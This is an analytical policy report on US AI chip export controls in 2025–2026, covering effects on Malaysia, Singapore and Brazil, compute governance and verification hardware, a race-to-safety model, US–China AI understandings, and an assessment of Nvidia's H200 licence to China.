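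Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data centres use Nvidia's chips, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in a week. The shares fell before BIS announced the rule, but investors already expected new controls. They were also reacting to the Megaspeed scandal, which had just led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive.

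Investment approvals had already slowed, from an average of 47.9 billion ringgit a quarter in the first half of 2026 to 27.7 billion in the third quarter (calculated from Mustaffa's nine-month total). Because of this slowdown, and because approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter, a low figure for 2027 will not in itself show that the rule caused it. Trump also plans to discourage American companies from building data centres abroad, which the Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates could affect about 10 percent of the country's pipeline.

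A former manager of a Malaysian project gave the most pessimistic forecast, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". He added that operators often reserve more electricity than they are sure to need, because locking in the price can be worth the penalty for not using it. Some of that capacity might therefore never have been built anyway. Operators say demand still exceeds supply, so other customers may want the space that Chinese companies leave, but those customers will also need chips that require a licence.

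Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should obey the rule and that he would give investors "clear direction" (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). On 24 November Washington put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist, and his ministry had an instruction sent to data centres to stop serving them. A week later Johari asked Washington for the names of companies that import Nvidia's chips, because Malaysia lacks the records to enforce the rule (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose who uses them.

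Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that he would accept American conditions on American companies but not on Chinese or other foreign ones, The Straits Times reports in *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the condition required chips that American companies make in Malaysia to go only to the United States. The November rule contains no such requirement, so he may have been talking about a different part of the negotiations.

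Singapore expects less damage. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but companies there use only about 1 percent of its chips, and most of the other chips behind that revenue never enter the country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong called the effect on this trade manageable and said he cared more about chips for local users (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He offered to help American officials with checks, although Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. On 1 December a senior American official praised its cooperation (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*). In a complaint similar to Malaysia's, Singapore's authorities say they got little information or help from Washington when they investigated Megaspeed in 2025.

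Brazil's place on the list is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. The licences could affect a supercomputer the federal government wants to buy and private data centres it promotes through its Redata programme (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*). The government said it was still assessing the impact (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*).

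### Did the controls cause a glut of older chips?

Some critics say the controls also hurt chipmakers in other countries, because Chinese companies that couldn't invest in advanced chips built factories for older ones and drove down prices. CSIS suggests that the growth in Chinese capacity for older chips may have been an unforeseen result of American policy. It reports that this capacity grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, and is now about half of the world's total. But most of that period came before the October 2022 controls, and CSIS gives no price data.

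Spending on chipmaking equipment in China fits the claim. It rose from $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, and much of the money went into factories for older chips. However, SMIC announced its four big new factories for such chips between July 2020 and August 2022, before the 2022 rule, so the rule can't have caused those announcements. In December 2020 the United States restricted SMIC's access to advanced equipment, which may have influenced the three later ones. The US Trade Representative investigated China's older chips and blamed Chinese industrial policy for the expansion.

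Prices fell for some products. Powerchip, a Taiwanese manufacturer, said in early 2025 that Chinese price cuts had largely driven it out of the market for display chips. But chip buyers had also ordered far too much during the 2021 shortage and spent the next two years using up their stocks, which would have lowered prices even without new Chinese factories. The glut has not lasted everywhere. In early 2026 TrendForce reported that manufacturers were raising prices for chips made on older, smaller wafers by 5 to 20 percent, as TSMC and Samsung closed some of their lines. The controls may have added to Chinese capacity, but nobody has shown how much of the fall in prices they caused.

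## Whether the controls make AI safer or easier to govern

Some supporters of chip controls hope for benefits beyond an American advantage. They argue that a government that can restrict compute can also slow dangerous AI projects, and that governments that can count each other's chips could agree on limits. Critics reply that the current controls make such an agreement less likely.

### Why compute is governable

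The argument comes mainly from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues compared compute with the other things an AI developer needs. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them and officials can count them. Inspectors can detect large numbers of chips because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Only a few companies make the best chips, so rules for those companies cover most of the supply.

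A count of chips also puts a ceiling on what their owner can train:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,500 H100s for three months if they ran 16-bit calculations at 40 percent of their peak speed. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes. Outsiders could notice a site like that, but they would probably miss a few dozen chips running a finished model. Governing compute therefore works better for large training runs than for most uses of AI.

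The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But regulators have to rely on figures that developers report themselves (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, developers can reach the same level two years later with an eighth of the compute. A regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ to keep covering models at that level. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier test results with less compute.

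### When a lead makes developers more careful

The safety argument for the controls is that a developer with a long lead can take precautions and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this idea mathematically. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

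A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a good result. If it stays behind, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ ÷ *e*, so the highest level of safety the leader can choose without losing the race is

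*s* = Δ ÷ *e* (but never more than 1)

The chance of disaster is therefore:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.25 | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, chip controls make AI safer if they lengthen the lead and more dangerous if they increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 but enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would increase from 40 to 50 percent. The model helps clarify the disagreement over controls, but it can't settle it because nobody has measured either quantity.

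Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams can increase the danger, which supports the argument for keeping the number of leading developers small. The danger also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, so counting a rival's chips could make a race more dangerous if the two sides have not agreed on limits.

In the model, only the gap between the leader and its closest rival matters. Today's leading American companies are one another's closest rivals, so denying chips to China gives Anthropic no extra time against OpenAI. The US government could use a national lead for safety only if it got all the American companies to slow down together, by law or by agreement.

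Companies have sometimes used a lead for safety. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when it was well ahead of its competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. Delaying a release, as both companies did, reduces misuse by the public but gives less protection against a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory.

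Other evidence is less encouraging. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team the next year, and people familiar with the work told Fortune the team never received that much. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is close to what the race model predicts.

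The controls probably accounted for no more than about three months of China's lag at the end of 2025, which is half the time OpenAI says it spent making GPT-4 safer. Even three months would be useful if American developers spent them on testing, but no rule requires them to.

Politicians can also use the race as a reason to remove safeguards. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it trades lasting protection for leads that disappear within months. One of his main figures, a fall in the US–China gap from nine to two percent, is based on users' preferences, so it is weak evidence about performance on the hardest tasks. His argument also concerns deregulation in general, and a government confident of its lead could instead tighten its rules. Trump has not done so, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation,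 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Open models and uncounted chips

Critics say the controls encourage Chinese developers to publish their models, which makes AI capabilities available to people the controls can't reach. Jin and colleagues find some support for this in Chinese policy documents, which link open technology to independence from foreign suppliers. But the documents also give other reasons for openness, such as common standards and a larger community of developers. Beijing was already promoting open innovation in 2015, so the controls may have strengthened this policy but did not start it.

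A developer can't recall an open-weight model after publishing it. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions modified by other people repeatedly matched or beat the official release of the same size. Users who can improve a model this way can also remove its safeguards, and a small model needs only a laptop. The controls may still reduce the danger from each release, because a developer with less compute has a weaker model to publish.

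The controls have also made Chinese compute harder to count. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, half of the 1.82 million H100 equivalents in China at the end of 2025 came from Chinese designers, and smugglers brought in another quarter. Foreign companies' sales records cover only the remaining quarter. Without the controls, Chinese firms would have bought more chips openly, though China would still have made some of its own.

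An inspector could count Huawei's chips at the factory, because very few Chinese plants can make them. That would require Beijing's consent, whereas Washington can get Nvidia's records without it.

### What export controls cannot verify

An export licence records who bought a chip and for what purpose. The controls themselves provide no way to check whether the buyer later moved the chip, rented it out or used it for something else, as Ansari notes. He rated 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware by how close they are to practical use. These are the most relevant to a treaty:

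| What a treaty partner might want to know or control | Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Electricity monitoring and inspection | Usable now |
| Where a particular chip is | Timed signals | Near-term |
| Whether a data centre is training AI | Patterns in power and network use | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| How much computing a chip has done | Tamper-resistant counter on the chip | Needs research and development |
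| Whether a training run followed the rules | Cryptographic record of the run | Needs research and development |
| Whether a large run may start | Digital approval by every party | Speculative |

Software that recognises AI training from power and network patterns has reached 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperate, but that may not be enough. If inspectors used it to check 1,000 computing jobs, ten of which broke the rules, and it was wrong 5 percent of the time in either direction, it would catch nine or ten violations but raise about 50 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their training.

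A counter on the chip would give firmer evidence. One design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit allows a fixed amount of computing, then blocks part of the chip until it receives a new signed permission. Ten thousand of these circuits would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

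To check what a developer trained, inspectors could have it save the model's state at intervals and record the data used in between. They could then rerun a few segments and check whether the results match. This is hard to do without exposing trade secrets. The H100 has a protected mode that can prove what software it ran, but Ansari says this mode does not yet work across many chips, and large training runs use thousands.

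Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, this would take until at least mid-2032, by which time the ban on selling chips may have lost much of its effect. Older chips without counters would be a minor problem, because chips more than four years old will make up less than 3 percent of total computing power if the amount sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

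Political trust may be harder to obtain than the technology. Ansari argues that treaty hardware only has to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, not prevent it. But China would have to accept such devices in its own data centres. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip and cited American proposals to track chips. The more Washington uses chip hardware to enforce its own controls, the less likely Beijing is to trust similar hardware under a treaty. Some researchers propose a system that would let several governments share the power to approve training runs, but nobody has built a prototype.

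### From licences to a treaty

Al Ramiah and colleagues include export controls in their plan for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training above a compute threshold. The plan also needs a register of chips, limits on production and hardware that stops unauthorised runs. Governments would set common rules, enforce them and verify compliance. The American controls provide experience with parts of this, such as classifying chips, licensing buyers and tracing shipments.

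Chip controls by themselves give China little reason to accept inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain for AI might offer China advanced chips if it let inspectors check its largest data centres. The American controls give Washington something to offer, but none of the rules since 2022 has proposed such a bargain. The offer also loses value as Chinese chips improve, and Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that Washington would have to offer better chips.

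### The understanding of November 2026

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they both thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or chips.

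The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Counting chips would not help verify the agreement, since a weapon can run its targeting software on very little hardware.

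The two countries had reached similar understandings before, under both looser and tighter chip controls:

| Date | Understanding on AI | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Hold talks between the governments | Tightened four weeks earlier |
| November 2024 | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Tightened two weeks later |
| May 2026 | Hold a new dialogue | H200 sales possible since January |
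| September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | H200 sales still possible |
| November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Tightened three days earlier |

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the first of these a "modest deliverable" because neither side had explained the form or substance of the talks. Later ones were often just as vague. When reporters asked Trump in May 2026 what guardrails he had discussed in Beijing, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026)). The H200 came up at the same summit, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) does not link the dialogue to chips.

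The September summit produced more concrete plans. Both governments announced the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries would also work together to prevent misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

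The chip controls evidently did not prevent any of these understandings, and there is little sign that they helped. No official has reported that China offered a commitment on AI in return for chips, and Bessent said competition between the two countries had nothing to do with the military understanding. China was already calling for international cooperation on AI in 2023, though a country that is behind may be more willing to discuss limits.

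There is some evidence that the controls hindered talks on AI safety. At the first round, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on AI. Two months later, Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear weapons because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which shows that it will suspend safety talks over other disputes. It did not do so over the November rule.

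The controls probably made little difference to the November understanding, mainly because it requires little of either side. They could matter much more in negotiations over inspecting data centres or limiting training runs, where each government would have to reveal how much compute it has.

### Safety and national advantage in official statements

American officials have mostly justified the controls as a way to limit China's military and preserve America's lead in AI. When they mention dangerous AI, they usually mean AI in the hands of rivals. Bessent, for example, said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a safety measure, because it cited the danger that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction and tried to protect such models from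 theft.

Xi speaks more often about safety and human control, but this too serves a national interest, because international limits would restrain the American companies that are ahead. Chinese officials have said much less about restricting China's own open-weight models.

The rules restrict chips mainly according to the buyer's location, headquarters and military connections. An American company can buy any number of chips without testing its models for dangerous abilities, and a Chinese company with excellent safety practices faces the same restrictions as a careless one. BIS could make safety tests a condition of export licences, as it already does with security measures and customer checks. But export licences would not cover the American data centres where companies train most of the leading models, so Congress would need to pass a separate law to require tests there.

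## The H200 licence put to every test

The H200 is the most powerful AI chip the US has let China buy since the controls began. Nvidia stopped the sales within a year of the decision to allow them, so the whole episode can be judged by each test.

### From approval to halt

President Trump announced in December 2025, a few weeks after meeting Xi, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put the policy into its rules in January 2026. By May Washington had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Brookings reported that none of them had bought an H200 by mid-May.

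Beijing caused the delay. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which allowed almost none until August. Brookings thinks Chinese officials expected Washington to cut off the H200 once companies relied on it, as it had with the H20.

In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Several other companies expected similar deliveries, according to 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). The American licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, but Beijing wanted companies to keep most of them in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia could ship there under the same policy. The obstacle was electricity, because if ten companies each kept 90,000 H200s in the city, the chips and their cooling would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, more than a tenth of Hong Kong's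 peak demand.

| Nvidia's quarter | Licensed sales to China | Share of data-centre revenue | Chinese sales in Nvidia's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| To July 2026 | Under $890 million | Under 1 percent | None |
| To October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2 percent | None |
| To January 2027 | Not yet known | Not yet known | None |

Nvidia left China out of its forecasts in May and August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). It still made sales there in both quarters. Its third forecast of zero, in November, was therefore weak evidence by itself that sales would stop. But Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, also told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

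Kress spoke the day after BIS filed its remote-access rule, during Jensen Huang's 11-day resignation (Betz, 2026, in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*). Nvidia may have stopped because of political pressure at home, because Beijing had approved no more purchases, or for some other reason.

### What the licence required

The January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is well under both limits, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far above them. The rule applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

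For each product, the cumulative TPP a seller exports to China may be at most half of what it has shipped to American customers. The count of American shipments starts at the product's launch, so the Chinese allowance never shrinks, even after Americans move on to newer chips. Because each product has its own allowance, China could import AMD's MI325X without using up any of its H200 quota.

The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military users and that such users will not get remote access to them. The buyer must explain how it checks its customers and secures the site. If anyone from China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places will rent the chips, BIS must receive their names. Before each shipment, an independent American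 laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States.

The rule does not mention the 25 percent payment that Trump announced along with the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, so the government collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January policy covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore imports the chips and owes the tariff before it ships them to China, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes.

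Trump imposed the tariff through a proclamation he signed on 14 January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. This is an odd use of the law because the chips are only passing through the United States. A court might see the tariff as, in effect, an export tax.

### Whether anyone could check the conditions

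BIS can check some of these conditions well. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia's sales records show how many H200s it has shipped to each country. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year under the policy, few enough to examine each one closely.

The promise about American supply is much harder to verify. During a shortage, nearly every advanced chip uses memory or factory time that another buyer wanted, and only the seller knows how it would otherwise have used that memory or factory time.

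Enforcement of the conditions on use depends mostly on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia. American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China, and a chip that passed its laboratory test can still be used for military work. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" what sellers certify, but the rule does not require it to publish the results.

One condition seems to conflict with how Chinese companies release models. A company that rents out its H200s may not give models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's approval. Alibaba and Tencent both rent out computing power and publish open-weight models. Read literally, the condition would stop them from publishing a model trained on these chips, because anyone could then download it. BIS would notice the publication but would struggle to prove which chips were used to train the model.

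Nvidia never reached the quantity limit, because Beijing let in far fewer chips than Washington had licensed. Nvidia's compliance is therefore no evidence that BIS could have enforced the limit.

### How much computing power China gained

Nvidia has not published the number of chips behind the $2.4 billion. An earlier Reuters report, from December 2025, said Nvidia was charging Chinese customers about $27,000 for each H200. At that price,

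$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 H200s

Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), so this is also 89,000 H100e. The figure would be 120,000 at $20,000 per chip and 69,000 at $35,000. Sales in the previous quarter could add up to 33,000 more at the central price.

| Compared with | H100e | 89,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available to Chinese firms at the end of 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 2.84 million | 3 percent |
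| The part of it inside China | 1.82 million | 5 percent |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 | 10 percent |
| Most that ten licensed companies could buy | 1 million | 9 percent |
| Chinese orders for 2026, as Reuters reported them in December 2025 | Over 2 million | Under 5 percent |
| McGuire's example of large H200 sales | 3 million | 3 percent |

Including the earlier quarter could raise each share by a little over a third. Even so, the sales were far smaller than Chinese buyers and American opponents had expected. But they were larger than Brookings expected in June, when it wrote that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in China and no prospect of regaining their old position.

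If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, 3 percent more compute would shorten China's lag by four or five days. The actual gain is probably smaller, because some buyers would otherwise have rented or smuggled chips, and some of the H200s may be sitting in Hong Kong without power.

The national average understates what a single company could do with its share. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H200s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, three times the threshold at which the European Union places extra duties on a model's developer. But ByteDance already had access to much more compute in Malaysia, so the delivery did not give it a new ability.

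### Revenue and other buyers

The decision relaxed a control, so the revenue from it indicates what the control had been costing. The $2.4 billion was 2.2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. Sales over the two quarters came to at most $3.3 billion, less than 7 percent of the $50 billion a year that Huang had said the Chinese market was worth.

The effect on research was probably slight. If Nvidia spends about six cents of each extra dollar on research, as it has in recent years, the $2.4 billion would fund about $140 million of it, compared with total operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the quarter.

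The American government may have gained more from the sales than Nvidia's laboratories did. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion would raise $600 million, or somewhat less if customs officers valued the chips below their final price. That is about eleven times the $55 million that BIS spends on enforcement each year, according to CNAS, though the tariff revenue goes to the Treasury rather than to BIS.

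The sales themselves took little supply from other buyers. Nvidia should produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, and the chips sold to China in the October quarter equal about 0.4 percent of that total.

The H200s that Nvidia made but did not sell may have taken more supply from other buyers than the ones it sold. In August it was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s built mainly for China. They contain enough high-bandwidth memory for roughly 370,000 of the faster B200s. Nvidia could not necessarily have made that many, since a B200 also needs more silicon and packaging than an H200, but some of the memory could have gone into chips that American or allied customers wanted.

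If the August figure is right and nearly all of the quarter's sales came after it, Nvidia would still have had more than 400,000 H200s in October, worth about $11 billion at the Chinese price. This is not a loss yet, because customers elsewhere may buy the chips while supply is short. But the unsold stock shows how one government can impose costs by approving a sale that the other then blocks. The certificate about American supply would not have prevented this, because it covers exports and these chips had not been shipped to China.

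### Whether the offer slowed Huawei

The administration had hoped that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's chips would not bother to develop good ones of their own. Huawei's results show no sign of this. Its output rose in 2026, and in September, while H200s were arriving, Huawei still could not meet demand and was raising prices.

These facts leave open whether American chips can take sales from Huawei. A company that can't fill its orders loses nothing when a few customers buy elsewhere, and 89,000 H100e was equal to only a tenth of Huawei's output for the year. Much larger sales of American chips might have lowered Huawei's prices and left it with less money for new factories.

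Beijing seems to have worried about that. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who wrote that substantial H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and give Chinese developers less reason to tune their software for domestic chips. Huang's argument for selling is similar. If Chinese officials kept the H200 out for this reason, they believed that American chips could hold back Huawei, which supports the theory behind the sales. That would also explain why the sales could not work in practice, since a government that understands the plan can refuse the chips.

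### What each camp predicted

| Question | Opponents of the sales | Supporters of the sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would China buy H200s? | Yes, in large numbers | Yes, and it would come to depend on them | Almost none until August, then a limited number |
| Would China gain much compute? | Yes, up to millions of H100e | Too little to threaten the American lead | About 3 percent more |
| Would Huawei lose sales? | No, because Chinese factories can't meet demand | Yes | No sign of it |
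| Would Nvidia earn much? | Not much more than from other buyers | Up to $50 billion a year | At most $3.3 billion in two quarters |

The imports were too small to help much in deciding between the licence's opponents and supporters. The opponents were right about Huawei, which sold everything it made, but it would have done so after such small imports even if they were wrong about the effect of larger ones. Supporters can say that the sales did no visible harm, but that is also unsurprising for a 3 percent increase.

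The episode is better evidence about Beijing's motives. McGuire thought China had refused the H20 to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed, and Beijing still kept it out for about eight months before letting in a small fraction of what the licences allowed. The simpler explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, though it could also have been bargaining for Blackwell chips.

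Chinese companies evidently still wanted H200s when their government let them buy, though some observers underestimated that demand. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argued in August that the chips had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese ones had cornered the market, but Nvidia then had its best quarter of licensed H200 sales. Huawei's higher prices also suggest that Chinese companies still wanted the H200.

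It is too early to judge the models that Chinese companies train on these chips. Most of the H200s arrived between August and October, and a company needs months to install them, train a large model and release it. So the wider gap between American and Chinese models in November doesn't show that the sales were harmless.

A real test would require Beijing to let in several hundred thousand chips a year and Washington to keep allowing their export. If Huawei then had unsold chips and cut its investment, Huang's argument would look much stronger. If Huawei still sold everything while Chinese models gained on American ones, the opponents would have the evidence this episode could not provide.
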